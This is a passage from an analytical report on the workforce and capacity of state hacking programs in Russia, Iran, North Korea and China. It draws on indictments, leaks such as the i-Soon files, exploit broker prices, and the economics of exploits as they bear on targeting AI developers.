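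The estimate of fifteen is far too low. *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018), by Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public data, found 305 people in a Russian vehicle database who had registered cars at the unit's address. Some may have left, and others there may not own a car, but a few hundred is a much better guess. American prosecutors had named eleven members of the unit by then, or about one for every 28 people on Bellingcat's list. The fish method fails because it needs two random catches, and prosecutors look for people who left evidence. An officer they have identified once is also easier to identify again.

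A list of defendants gives little more than a minimum headcount. It cannot show how large a unit is, what share of its staff are operators or whether it is growing. A longer list may mean only that investigators have improved or that a government has decided to publish more. Britain sanctioned 18 GRU officers in July 2025, but that does not mean the GRU had added 18 hackers. The number of victims does not show a unit's size either. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed charges against three officers of Center 16, a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, whose campaign it said had put malware on more than 17,000 devices. Three people could not plausibly have managed all those devices by hand, but the number of devices does not imply that thousands of officers were involved.

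There is little other evidence on the FSB. In November 2021 Ukraine's security service named five FSB officers in occupied Crimea as members of a hacking group and blamed the group for more than 5,000 attacks. Their location suggests that the FSB also hacks from regional offices, which a list of its Moscow units would miss.

The best-known figure for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, covers a single operation. The US government holds the SVR responsible for a 2020 campaign that reached thousands of organisations through SolarWinds software. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told CBS in February 2021 that his company's analysts believed more than 1,000 engineers had worked on it. If he was right, this one operation employed as many people as Zecurion had counted in the whole country. But Microsoft inferred the number from the attackers' work. It was also a victim, and may have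 had a reason to favour a high estimate, because a breach by a large team is less embarrassing than a breach by a small one.

Leaked contractor files add little information about headcount. In 2023 a group of news organisations published documents from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software company, including some about tools for the GRU. The documents are evidence of what the agencies wanted to buy, but a tool's specification does not show how many officers use it.

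If Russia has six main hacking units (three in the GRU, two in the FSB and one in the SVR) and each has 100 to 500 people, they have 600 to 3,000 government staff in total. If each has 300, as Unit 26165 does, the total is 1,800. This estimate is rough because the number of units is a simplification and most of the sizes are guesses. It also leaves out contractors and criminals who work for the state.

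### Iran's small teams

Iran's hackers often work for small companies that serve the Revolutionary Guards (IRGC) or the intelligence ministry (MOIS), so American cases against them tend to involve groups about the size of a small office. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Justice charged seven employees of two companies that worked for the IRGC with flooding the websites of 46 financial institutions with traffic. The Iranian state counted one of the seven men's hacking towards his compulsory military service.

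A small group can attack many targets when they are easy. In 2018, prosecutors charged nine people connected with the Mabna Institute, a company that stole research for the IRGC and other customers. The group sent deceptive emails to more than 100,000 professors and broke into about 8,000 of their accounts, at 144 American universities and 176 in other countries. That is about 36 universities per defendant over several years, though the real team may have been larger. Nine people would break into far fewer accounts at companies that guard them properly.

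The fullest staff list is for Rana Intelligence Computing, a front company for Iran's intelligence ministry, MOIS. In September 2020 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Rana and 45 people who had worked there, including managers, programmers and hackers. According to the Treasury, the company had targeted hundreds of people and organisations in more than 30 countries. The 45 may not all have worked there at the same time.

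In autumn 2025 an anonymous group calling itself KittenBusters began publishing internal files from Charming Kitten, hackers who work for the IRGC's intelligence organisation. Researchers at the security companies CloudSEK and DomainTools said the files included daily work reports and records of staff hours and performance. Such records could eventually give a better measure of capacity than any headcount, because they link hours of work to particular targets. But they come from one organisation, and whoever leaked them chose what to release.

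These cases support only a loose guess about the number of hackers in Iran as a whole. Twenty teams of 10 to 50 people would total 200 to 1,000, but nobody outside Iran knows how many teams there are. The guess also leaves out officials who assign targets and read what the hackers steal, as well as activists who may act for the state only occasionally.

### The four programs side by side

The figures for the four states count such different things that ranking them by size would be misleading, though China's program is almost certainly the largest. North Korea may well have more people than Russia, since South Korea's estimate for the North is several times the rough Russian total, but that estimate is a broad count of personnel, while the Russian total is a guess about a few units. The figures also don't measure skill. Russia's smaller workforce probably includes more people who can break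 into a well-defended network than Iran's does.

As with China, having too few people is unlikely to stop Russia or North Korea from pursuing any single target. The 1,700 people in North Korea's attack organisations could fill more than 100 teams of 15, and one GRU unit could fill about 20. This is less clear for Iran, where a company of Rana's size could form at most three such teams, and only if its managers are counted. A long operation against a difficult target might therefore occupy much of its staff.

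In the table, confidence refers to how well each figure measures what it counts, which is often much less than a whole program.

| State | Figure | Source | Date | What it counts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40,000 to 100,000 | Wray's 50-to-1 ratio, multiplied by FBI staff numbers | 2019 to 2024 | Probably everyone in the program | Low |
| China | 1,500 to 30,000 | The same range, with assumed shares for foreign hacking and operators | 2019 to 2024 | Operators | Very low |
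| North Korea | 8,400 | South Korea's Cyber Operations Command, in The Korea Times | October 2024 | Cyber personnel, probably with support staff and without most IT workers | Medium as an order of magnitude |
| North Korea | About 1,700 | Asia Economy | After 2020 | Staff of attack organisations | Low |
| Russia | About 1,000 | Zecurion | January 2017 | Cyber troops | Low |
| Russia | 600 to 3,000 | Six units at an assumed 100 to 500 people each | 2018 to 2024 | Government staff in the main hacking units | Very low |
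| Russia | 305 | Bellingcat | October 2018 | People with cars registered at one GRU unit's address | Medium |
| Russia | 26 | U.S. Department of Justice | 2018 to 2024 | GRU officers charged in four cases | High as a minimum |
| Iran | 200 to 1,000 | Twenty assumed teams of 10 to 50 people | 2016 to 2025 | Staff of hacking teams | Very low |
| Iran | 45 | U.S. Treasury | September 2020 | People who had worked for one MOIS front company | Medium |

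## How contractors add capacity, and at what price

When a state wants more hacking than its own staff can do, it can hire private companies and freelancers. China's market is the best documented, largely because of a leak from i-Soon, a company with offices in Shanghai and Chengdu. In February 2024 an unknown person put more than 570 of its files online, including contracts, price lists, staff tables and thousands of chat messages. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a series by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, describes how far such firms have industrialised espionage for the Chinese state.

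The leaked i-Soon files are probably genuine. *Unmasking I-Soon*, an early analysis by the security company SentinelOne, left the question open, but two i-Soon employees told reporters that the company and the police were investigating the leak, according to The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China's commercial hacking industry*. In March 2025 American prosecutors described many of the same customers and products in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, though they may have drawn on the leak, and the charges remain allegations. SentinelOne thought that whoever chose the files wanted to embarrass i-Soon, so complaints about pay and clients are probably overrepresented.

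### From request to sale

i-Soon sold mainly to local offices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the MPS, the civilian intelligence service and the national police, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. Natto Thoughts, a research blog, counted 120 contracts in the leaked files from the Chengdu office. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* breaks them down: 66 were with police bureaus, 22 with state security bureaus, one with the PLA and 31 with other agencies, state-owned companies, institutes and universities. Drew Thompson, a former US defence official who studied the files, found no client at the level of a ministry.

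Some sales began with an order. In December 2016 Wang Liyu, a police officer in Chengdu, told i-Soon to attack a New York publication that opposes the Chinese Communist Party, and the company flooded the publication's website with traffic until it went down. But an order didn't guarantee a result. In July 2018 a police officer asked for several email accounts at a Texas group that promotes religious freedom in China. In June 2020 an officer was still directing i-Soon to break into the same group, and prosecutors list the case only as an attempt.

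In other cases i-Soon stole data first and looked for a buyer afterwards. Staff searched for databases with an obvious customer, such as Vietnamese traffic data for the police in Yunnan, which borders Vietnam. This speculative hacking may have been more common than hacking to order. The U.S. Department of Justice says the two ministries paid contractors to attack specific victims "in some cases" and that the hackers chose victims speculatively "in many other cases".

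i-Soon then had to persuade a bureau that the data was worth having. In July 2022 it broke into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly and offered the contents to several MSS branch offices. As a selling point, it showed them a message that members of a religious group banned in China had sent to an Assembly representative. A contractor can also lose access before anyone pays for it. In late 2022 Chen Cheng, i-Soon's former chief operating officer, tried to sell the MSS several inboxes at South Korea's foreign ministry. An associate had given him samples of the contents but had since lost access and never regained it.

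i-Soon charged the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each inbox that it successfully hacked, and more if the customer wanted it to analyse the contents. A bureau that buys on these terms pays nothing for failures. The contractor pays for them in wages, so the number of attempts can grow without any official approving a larger budget.

The company could sell the same data to more than one buyer. In February 2017 it took emails from an executive at a Hong Kong newspaper and gave them to Wang, the Chengdu officer. By May it had supplied data from the same account to the MSS. Copying the emails took almost no work, so two agencies got the intelligence for one team's effort. When two Chinese groups break into the same network separately, as Kozy reports they often do, the state uses two teams. A market can therefore save operators' time even when the state pays twice.

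i-Soon also sold bureaus the means to hack for themselves. In 2018 police used its Gmail software to get into the account of an employee at a Manhattan newspaper. A contract with the police in Bayingolin, a prefecture in Xinjiang, went further, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Besides data on Uyghurs abroad, i-Soon offered to train officers to attack networks, help them pass proficiency tests and equip the bureau to run its own operations. Training adds to the state's capacity for longer than a stolen inbox does, because the officers can continue after the contract ends.

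### The people at i-Soon

i-Soon was a small company with many customers. HarfangLab, a French security firm, put its workforce at roughly 70, while prosecutors say that it had over 100 employees "at certain times". The leaked list of staff cleared for secret work includes people in human resources, multimedia design and document security. If 15 to 40 percent of the company were operators, the same share that the estimate for China's whole program assumes, i-Soon had between 10 and 40 of them. Even the high figure is less than one for each of its 43 customers, although the company didn't serve all of them at the same time.

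Prosecutors put i-Soon's revenue at tens of millions of dollars in about 2021, and its executives expected about $75 million by 2025. Revenue per employee would help measure how much work such a firm does, but it can't be calculated reliably because neither headcount is dated. Hacked inboxes were probably not the main source of income. To earn $20 million from them in a year, i-Soon would have had to sell about 270 at its highest price or 2,000 at its lowest. Software, training and other services probably brought in much of the rest.

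The company's employees received little of this money. A payroll table for October 2022, which the Jamestown Foundation examined, shows most of the technical staff in Chengdu earning 10,000 to 16,000 yuan a month ($1,390 to $2,220). Only three people in the technology department earned more, and support staff earned as little as 3,500 yuan. The better-paid half earned reasonable salaries for Chengdu, where a central one-bedroom flat rented for about 2,800 yuan a month. Still, employees complained about pay in the chats, and some hoped to move to Qi An Xin, a much larger security company.

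When people leave a contractor, the state doesn't necessarily lose their work. Liang Guodong had left i-Soon when he tried to break into the US Department of Commerce in May 2018, and Chen was still offering inboxes to the MSS after he left. Zhou Shuai, a freelance data broker, had worked in i-Soon's consulting division. High turnover may weaken a firm without shrinking the country's supply of hackers. It also makes it hard to add up headcounts across firms, because the same person can appear at two companies and then as a freelancer.

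Most i-Soon employees had a vocational qualification instead of a university degree, according to the leaked staff lists. The company's record of attacks is better evidence of their hacking skill than their qualifications are. In October 2017, i-Soon sent deceptive emails to more than a hundred accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and got nothing. The company's rules for such emails, whose date is unknown, begin by forbidding staff to send them in batches. Liang's attempt on about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce also failed, partly because one of the department's agencies required a second proof of identity at login. i-Soon advertised software that could get around this defence in some cases, but Liang may not have had it.

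i-Soon did much better against less careful victims. It read email at a US-funded news service in 2019 and 2022, got into at least 21 accounts at an American state university in 2020, and seems to have kept access to Sciences Po, a French university, for almost ten years. A few operations required more skill. Security researchers have linked the company to a 2022 attack on Comm100, a Canadian company whose chat software thousands of businesses use, and to spyware on the phones of senior Tibetans. These links are less certain than the email cases because they are based on matching technical traces rather than a client's order or an invoice.

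### QTFY and the tool sellers

i-Soon mostly sold the work of its people, and Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology shows how a contractor can also sell machinery. Its hackers call themselves QTFY. According to FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and two military cyber organisations, the company dates from 2018 and employs former PLA members who use their old contacts to win contracts and subcontracts. It has had business ties with MSS units and with larger Chinese security companies. Its hackers also buy and sell exploits, and access to victims' networks, through freelance brokers.

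QTFY built two main products. QScan searches the internet for vulnerable systems and attacks them with a library of more than 200 exploits. It sends the work to a pool of rented servers, mostly outside China, and on one day in 2024 it processed over two million scanning and attack tasks. QTRouter hides the attackers' location by passing their traffic through hacked household devices and commercial relay services. Both QTFY's staff and government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan used it, so several government offices did not have to build their own network.

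The advisory gives 23 dated examples of QTFY's activity between 2018 and 2026. In eight of them, the hackers scanned a target for weaknesses and failed to get in. Those targets included the Department of Energy, two election systems, a children's hospital and the US Senate. For most of the other 15, the agencies name the flaw that QTFY exploited but do not say what it obtained. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* reported breaches at multiple federal agencies and named the Senate among the targets, but the agencies say the attempt on the Senate failed.

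QTFY succeeded against many targets at once when it had a suitable flaw. In May 2024 it used one in a widely sold security gateway to take data from more than 300 organisations, including defence contractors and universities. That September it used three zero-days, flaws for which no fix existed, against several targets, including three Department of Energy laboratories. Six years earlier, an ordinary scan of the same department had failed. A firm like this is probably limited by its supply of new flaws, since its scanners can try thousands of targets without occupying its staff.

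In August 2026 American authorities seized web addresses that both tools needed to work. Leong (2026), in *FBI Seizes Chinese Hacker Platforms That Targeted NASA And The Senate*, reported that this disabled them worldwide. The tools may soon return. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, points out that after the United States disrupted another Chinese network of hijacked devices in December 2023, a sister network more than doubled in size. QTFY is also not the only company in this business. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*, attributes a network of more than 200,000 devices to hackers working for Integrity Technology Group, a company in Beijing.

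A supplier can be very small. Researchers at the security firm CyCraft found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up of about ten people, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times (*China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*). The start-up sold hacking software to at least four hacking groups for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, and sometimes used a commercial chatbot to help write the software. One customer's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, a group that the US government says Beijing backs.

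One sale to each of the four groups would have brought in 1.2 million to 2 million yuan, or 120,000 to 200,000 yuan per employee. Most of i-Soon's technical staff earned 120,000 to 192,000 yuan a year, so if the start-up paid similar wages, four sales a year would roughly have covered them. The actual number of sales is unknown, but a business that can survive on so few customers is easy to start, and each group that buys its software can use its own developers for other work.

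### How much more could the market supply?

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price goes up by 1 percent. Nobody can calculate it for Chinese hacking, because the leaks show prices but not how the amount of work changed when those prices moved. The leaked prices do show that the state pays little.

| Product | Seller | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hacked inbox | i-Soon | $10,000 to $75,000 | U.S. Department of Justice |
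| Data from Vietnam's economy ministry | i-Soon | $55,000 | The Record |
| Software for secretly collecting email | i-Soon | $125,000 for one year, $330,000 for three | Jamestown Foundation |
| Software for monitoring and controlling Twitter accounts | i-Soon | About $97,000 for one year, $210,000 for three | Jamestown Foundation |
| Hacking software | Ten-person start-up | 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $42,000 to $69,000) | The Straits Times |

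Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, called the price for the Vietnamese data "pretty damn cheap". He told The Record that it reflects the numbers of buyers and sellers, and also how poorly the victim protected itself. If the price is low because many firms compete, the state can buy more at once, but if the ministry was just easy to break into, the price is a poor guide to what data from a better-protected victim would cost. i-Soon and a rival, Chengdu 404, colluded on bids at their customers' expense, so some prices were probably higher than they would have been under open competition.

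Other evidence points to spare capacity for ordinary targets. i-Soon's employees gambled on mahjong in the office. Its salespeople sought business from provincial governments down to third-tier cities, and in one chat an employee who was short of money suggested selling material from NATO at a lower price. Firms with more orders than they could fill would have less reason to seek customers or cut prices. Time spent on speculative hacking is also spare capacity. If operators spend a fifth of their time stealing data that nobody buys, moving that time to paid work would raise useful output by 25 percent without new hires.

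Some of this spare capacity may be of little use, however. i-Soon's sales staff reported that customers were unhappy with the quality of its data and hard to collect payment from. In 2022 the company was also late paying Chengdu 404 about $140,000. Idle hackers whose work the police won't pay for are unlikely to be much help against harder targets, such as a bank or an intelligence agency.

The way bureaus pay also discourages contractors from pursuing difficult targets. Five technical employees on i-Soon's usual salaries cost about $7,000 to $11,000 a month. Counting only wages, a $10,000 fee for an inbox would cover about a month of the team's work, and a $75,000 fee would cover seven to eleven months. The MSS team in the jet-engine case spent more than five years on related targets. To get similar persistence from a contractor, a state would have to pay for time instead of results and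 accept that it might get nothing.

In the chat about cheaper NATO material, the other employee said that a client had already tried to get into NATO, did not think it feasible and wasn't very interested. But SentinelOne lists NATO among the organisations that i-Soon appears to have compromised, and one of the employees claimed to have material from NATO's secretary general. The chat doesn't establish whether i-Soon compromised NATO, but it shows that a famous target could be a poor commercial prospect.

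Some contractors can reach well-defended targets, though. Yin Kecheng, a freelancer, told an associate in 2013 that he hoped to earn enough from stolen American data to buy a car, according to the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025). The US Department of Justice alleges that he took part in the break-in at the US Treasury in late 2024. At least once, he passed sensitive data to Zhou Shuai, who worked with an i-Soon employee to sell it. A mediocre company can therefore help sell data stolen by a hacker much better than its own staff.

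Supply is therefore probably elastic for ordinary hacking but not for difficult hacking. Money alone would not explain the difference, because doubling the highest technical salary at i-Soon for 20 people would cost only about $700,000 a year. But higher pay would mostly attract people who already hack for another company or agency, or who defend Chinese networks, so the buyer would gain much more capacity than the country as a whole until new people had learned the trade.

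The amount of outsourcing also suggests that state agencies lack the staff for everything Xi Jinping now expects of them, according to the Jamestown Foundation. It says the MSS and the PLA pursue strategic intelligence while firms like i-Soon take on softer targets such as foreign telephone companies. Cary adds that the police are less likely than other agencies to have their own hackers. Police contractors therefore do not substitute for state operators, and ending their contracts would free few people for other work. The MSS has its own hackers, so contractors can take over routine jobs and leave its best staff free for difficult ones.

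### Front companies and criminals elsewhere

Many of Iran's companies resemble a government office more than a business. Rana, for example, was a front company like Hainan Xiandun in China. An agency can direct a front company's workers as it would its own staff, but has no wider pool to draw on when those workers are busy. The Mabna Institute had several customers, which made it more like i-Soon.

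Russia buys software from private firms such as NTC Vulkan and can also call on criminals. In 2017 the U.S. Department of Justice charged two FSB officers with directing and paying criminal hackers in a case over the theft of Yahoo accounts. Criminals earn their own living between state jobs, so an agency gets a reserve of skilled people without keeping them on its payroll. However, it can't assume they will drop a profitable crime whenever it calls. No public evidence on either country's contractors is as detailed as i-Soon's contracts and payroll, so it is impossible to say whose supply is more elastic.

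### Who chooses the targets

If firms choose many of their own victims, it is unclear how far the Chinese state directs them. Vicens (2026), in *Chinese hackers vulnerable to U.S. arrest if they travel, FBI official says*, quotes Brett Leatherman, an assistant director of the FBI, as saying that China's hack-for-hire ecosystem has "gotten out of control". Leatherman spoke days after Italy extradited a Chinese contractor to the United States, and warned other hackers that they could be arrested abroad. The published quotation is too short to show whether he meant that Beijing can't restrain the firms or that their activity has grown too large.

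There is good evidence for loose control. When an i-Soon employee hacked a university that was not on the target list, the supervisor dismissed it as an accident. Hackers sold other buyers the data that the government didn't want. i-Soon cheated its official customers on bids, and then somebody published its files. Loose control also benefits Beijing, the FBI noted in 2025, because the state can plausibly deny responsibility for what a private firm did. A government that valued deniability highly might tolerate much disorder. The embarrassment of the i-Soon leak did not end the trade. QTFY was still doing business with MSS units in June 2026, more than two years later.

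Yet most of the victims in the i-Soon indictment are critics of the Communist Party, religious organisations, news outlets or foreign governments, all of which interest the police or the MSS. Prosecutors may have picked the most political cases, but a firm that depends on government customers has a strong reason to steal what they will buy. The bureaus can therefore guide its choice of targets through their purchases, without naming a victim in advance.

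Agencies can also direct a contractor after the break-in. i-Soon got into the email server of a large American religious organisation and offered both ministries access to the inboxes, and at least one agency responded with further directions. In the extradited contractor's case, prosecutors say an MSS officer directed him to particular scientists' accounts after the contractor had reported his hacking. This saves managers' time, which is scarce in any agency, because officials manage an operation only once it looks promising and spend no time on the many break-ins that lead nowhere.

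In exchange for the saving, the state has less say over which flaws the firms use up, which victims they alert, and when. A careless contractor could break into a company that an MSS team had been quietly watching for a year and prompt the company to search its whole network. Speculative attacks also leave systems open to other intruders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and some of those intruders may be China's rivals.

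SentinelOne concluded from the range of i-Soon's customers that a contractor's past targets are a poor guide to its next ones. A firm that has spent years reading exiles' email could try to hack an AI developer as soon as it heard that some bureau would pay for the data, and no official would have to take an operator off another task.

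## Which inputs run short before people do

Having idle contractors, or even thousands of hackers, may not help a state break into a well-defended company. Benincasa (2024) argues in *From World Champions to State Assets* that Wray's 50-to-1 ratio hides how much China depends on a small pool of elite civilian researchers. These researchers find the software flaws that China's contracted hackers then use.

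Max Smeets, who studies military cyber forces, argues in the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that outsiders learn very little from knowing that a state has 50 or 500 hackers, because they can't see the hackers' skills. A count of fighter jets, by contrast, gives a rough idea of what an air force can do. Smeets adds that skills fade, so a team that pulled off a difficult operation might not manage it ten years later, even with the same members.

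Smeets thinks untargeted hacking is easy and targeted hacking is often hard. He compares hacking to stealing a handbag. A thief who will take any bag needs a dark street and a hammer, while one who must take a particular bag from a particular moving car at 2 pm needs information, planning and helpers. i-Soon could usually look for an easier victim, but a state that wants one company's model weights can't get them from a different company with worse security.

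### Five inputs

The table compares the five inputs in Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*. The training times are his, and most of the other entries are rough judgements.

| Input | What it contributes | Time to add more | Can several teams use it at once? | Does use destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Skill and judgement | Six weeks to over a year of training, then practice | No, though methods spread | No, but skills fade |
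| Exploits | A way past a product's defences | Short if someone is selling, unpredictable otherwise | Yes | Yes, once defenders find and fix the flaw |
| Tools | Software for working inside a network | Weeks to years | Yes | Partly, as defenders learn to recognise them |
| Infrastructure | Servers, relays and test networks | Days for a server, years for a large test network | Mostly | Exposure ruins servers and relays, but not test networks |
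| Organisation | Choice of targets, approval and coordination | Years | Yes, until managers run out of time | No |

Some armed forces believe that a six-week course is enough to train an operator, while others have concluded that it takes at least a year. Smeets doubts that a longer course solves the problem, because many of the best hackers taught themselves as children or learned at hacker camps. China's first generation of hackers took more than a decade to mature. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, a group of early hackers known as the "Red 40" had founded leading security companies and led some of the country's best research laboratories by the mid-2010s.

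Expertise spreads, but more slowly than software. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says of China's hacking competitions that a great hacker may do in one step what takes an average hacker three, and that others can copy the shorter route once they have seen it. This improves ordinary operators, but someone still has to find new routes.

### Exploits and what they cost

A zero-day becomes an N-day once the software's maker learns of the flaw, whether or not a fix exists. Attackers often have to combine several flaws into a chain to compromise a well-protected product.

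Most operations don't need a zero-day. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking office at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, as saying that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without one. Smeets calls exploits perhaps the least important of the five inputs, though a program with good people can still lack the exploit that a particular target requires.

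Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the best public count, found that attackers used 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google attributed 42 of the 90. State espionage groups accounted for 15 of those and commercial spyware companies for 18, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Financially motivated groups accounted for the other nine.

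| Zero-days attributed to | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| North Korean groups | Not given | 5 | 0 |
| All state espionage groups | Not given | Not given | 15 |

SecurityWeek reported that 12 of the 15 state cases are firm and three are likely. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* attributes seven of the firm cases to China, so all three likely cases are probably China's too.

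Ten zero-days a year is one for about every 600 Chinese operators, if the middle estimate of 6,250 operators is right. The true number of zero-days is certainly higher. If the 48 unattributed zero-days had the same mix of users as the 42 attributed ones, China's total would be about 21, and nobody knows how many more went undetected. Charrier and colleagues think they miss many attacks on edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, because most of these can't run the software that detects intrusions. American agencies say that QTFY, the Nanjing contractor, used three zero-days in September 2024 alone. That would be more than half the number Google attributed to all of China that year, which suggests that Google missed some. North Korea's fall from five to none may also reflect luck in detection more than lost ability.

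Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated that the US government kept "probably dozens" of zero-days a year in 2015 and 2016, according to Smeets. Even a rich and mature program may therefore have only dozens of new ones a year, spread over many products.

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and sell them to governments, and some publish what they will pay. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiles prices from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates:

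| What the exploit gets into | Crowdfense's price |
|---|---|
| An iPhone, with no action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million |
| A desktop computer, through the Chrome browser | $1.5 million |
| The software that separates virtual machines on a server | $500,000 |
| A Cisco or Fortinet firewall or router | $100,000 |
| A home router | $50,000 |

TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, calls exploits for edge devices "affordable enough to burn". It has a commercial interest because it runs a rival program that buys flaws and reports them to the manufacturers. But the gap is too wide for TrendAI's presentation to explain.

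Published prices are offers, and actual payments can be much lower. In 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertised up to $20 million for some phone exploits, according to SecurityWeek. Between 2022 and 2025 the broker bought eight stolen zero-day exploits from Peter Williams, an employee of the American contractor Trenchant, for about $1.3 million, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero for trafficking stolen US government*. That is about $160,000 each. A thief can't bargain openly, so this price is a poor guide to what a legitimate seller would accept. Trenchant had built the tools for the US government and select allies, and the broker resold them to at least one unauthorised user, according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026). Theft can therefore give a program exploits its own researchers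 could not have found.

Top prices for phone exploits have risen quickly. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for one in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024, when it announced a total budget of $30 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. At $5 million to $7 million each, that budget would buy only four to six iPhone exploits.

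### The cost of burning an exploit

An exploit stops working once the software's maker has issued a fix and the target has installed it. So if one victim notices the attack, the program may lose the exploit for every other target, which hackers call burning it. The expected loss from each use is the added chance of discovery multiplied by what the program still hoped to gain from the exploit elsewhere.

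Suppose a program has an exploit for a common firewall and plans to use it on 300 organisations, about as many as QTFY reached with one flaw in May 2024. If each organisation is worth $10,000, i-Soon's lowest price for an inbox, the planned uses are worth $3 million, or thirty times what Crowdfense would pay for the exploit. Using it on a small firm with a 1 percent chance of noticing costs an expected $30,000, compared with $600,000 for an AI developer with a 20 percent chance of noticing.

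That is still less than 1 percent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Losing a firewall exploit would hardly deter a state that badly wanted a model's weights. It might hesitate if the exploit was its only way to read a rival government's messages, because that access may be worth far more than any broker's price for the exploit.

The order of attacks also matters. If the program attacks the AI developer first, it risks losing the other 300 victims. If it leaves the developer until last, one of the 300 may expose the exploit before then. An exploit keeps some of its value after the flaw is fixed, because many organisations are slow to install the fix. TrendAI describes a group that began exploiting a flaw in a remote-access product in mid-March 2025, about a month after the maker had fixed it. A company that updates its systems within days is a poor target for an exploit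 whose flaw has already been fixed.

Charrier and colleagues believe Chinese espionage groups have become better at sharing exploits, because otherwise separate groups now start using new flaws sooner after disclosure. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a post that quotes Google's researchers, describes several spyware companies and suspected state groups using the same iPhone exploit in separate campaigns. Sharing spreads the cost of discovering a flaw over more operations, but one careless user can expose the exploit and shorten its useful life for everyone.

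Hackers can also replenish the supply of software flaws by breaking into companies. In a 2025 campaign that Google links to China, hackers stole intellectual property from technology firms, possibly including source code, which could help them find new flaws in those firms' products. An operator doing this work produces no intelligence for a ministry now but may make later operations possible.

### China's pipeline of flaws

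China gets many flaws without buying them. Since September 2021, its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have required organisations operating there to report zero-days to the authorities within 48 hours. The state may therefore learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it, and can choose whether to use it.

Within months, Chinese authorities punished Alibaba Cloud as a warning to others. In November 2021 one of its engineers found Log4Shell, a flaw in software used by millions, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. According to Benincasa, the authorities fined Alibaba for not telling them about the flaw and suspended its information-sharing partnership with the industry ministry.

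Companies can voluntarily submit software flaws to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), which runs a national database of them. These companies fall into three tiers by how many flaws they submit each year, and 29 are in the top tier. Recorded Future showed in 2017 that the MSS assesses how useful submissions are for intelligence work. Kozy says the ministry uses China's excellent research to hoard exploits.

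The research depends on very few people. Benincasa found that Chinese researchers supplied 27 percent of the world's reports of flaws to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android from 2017 to 2023. One company, Cyber Kunlun, made over 40 percent of the Chinese reports to Microsoft between 2021 and 2023, and one man, Yuki Chen, made over 60 percent of Cyber Kunlun's, or about a quarter of all Chinese reports to Microsoft. Lawfare's *How China’s Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* reaches the same conclusion from a longer report by Benincasa, which says recent Chinese discoveries depend heavily on "a handful" of researchers.

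After Chen and some colleagues left the security company Qihoo 360 in 2020 to found Cyber Kunlun, Qihoo reported far fewer vulnerabilities to Microsoft and the new firm reported more. A ministry that hired someone like Chen might gain little if his company had already been passing his discoveries to it.

This evidence covers only flaws that researchers chose to report, so it leaves out anyone who works for the state in secret. Finding a flaw is also only the first step in building an exploit. If Chinese researchers tell Microsoft about a flaw, Microsoft can fix it, so it is puzzling that the pipeline seems to help Chinese spies as much as it does. Benincasa raises this problem and asks whether slow fixes, careless victims or chains of several flaws explain it.

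Benincasa says the state gets these flaws for free, but it doesn't choose what the researchers study. They study phones, browsers and Windows, because finding flaws there earns them prizes, bounties and reputation. To find flaws in an AI developer's own internal software, a program would have to assign specialists, and their work would be of little use against other targets. This leaves aside whether AI systems can do some of the searching.

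### Tools, test networks and relays

After breaking into a network, attackers need software to move around it, copy data and stay hidden. Several teams can use the same tools, but once a security company has analysed a tool, the company's customers can detect it wherever it appears. TrendAI found a mix of free and custom-made tools in data leaked from the computer of a hacker it thinks is aligned with China, and took this as a sign of limited resources. The mix could also be deliberate, since an attacker has no reason to expose a custom tool where a free one will do.

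The most demanding operations require a place to practise. Before the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel reportedly built a replica of part of the Iranian plant, using centrifuges from Libya, and tested their code on it. That took nuclear engineers as well as hackers. Smeets considers spending on cyber ranges, the networks used for such practice, one of the better signs of real capability. He says many European ranges cost a few million, while the US Army is investing a billion.

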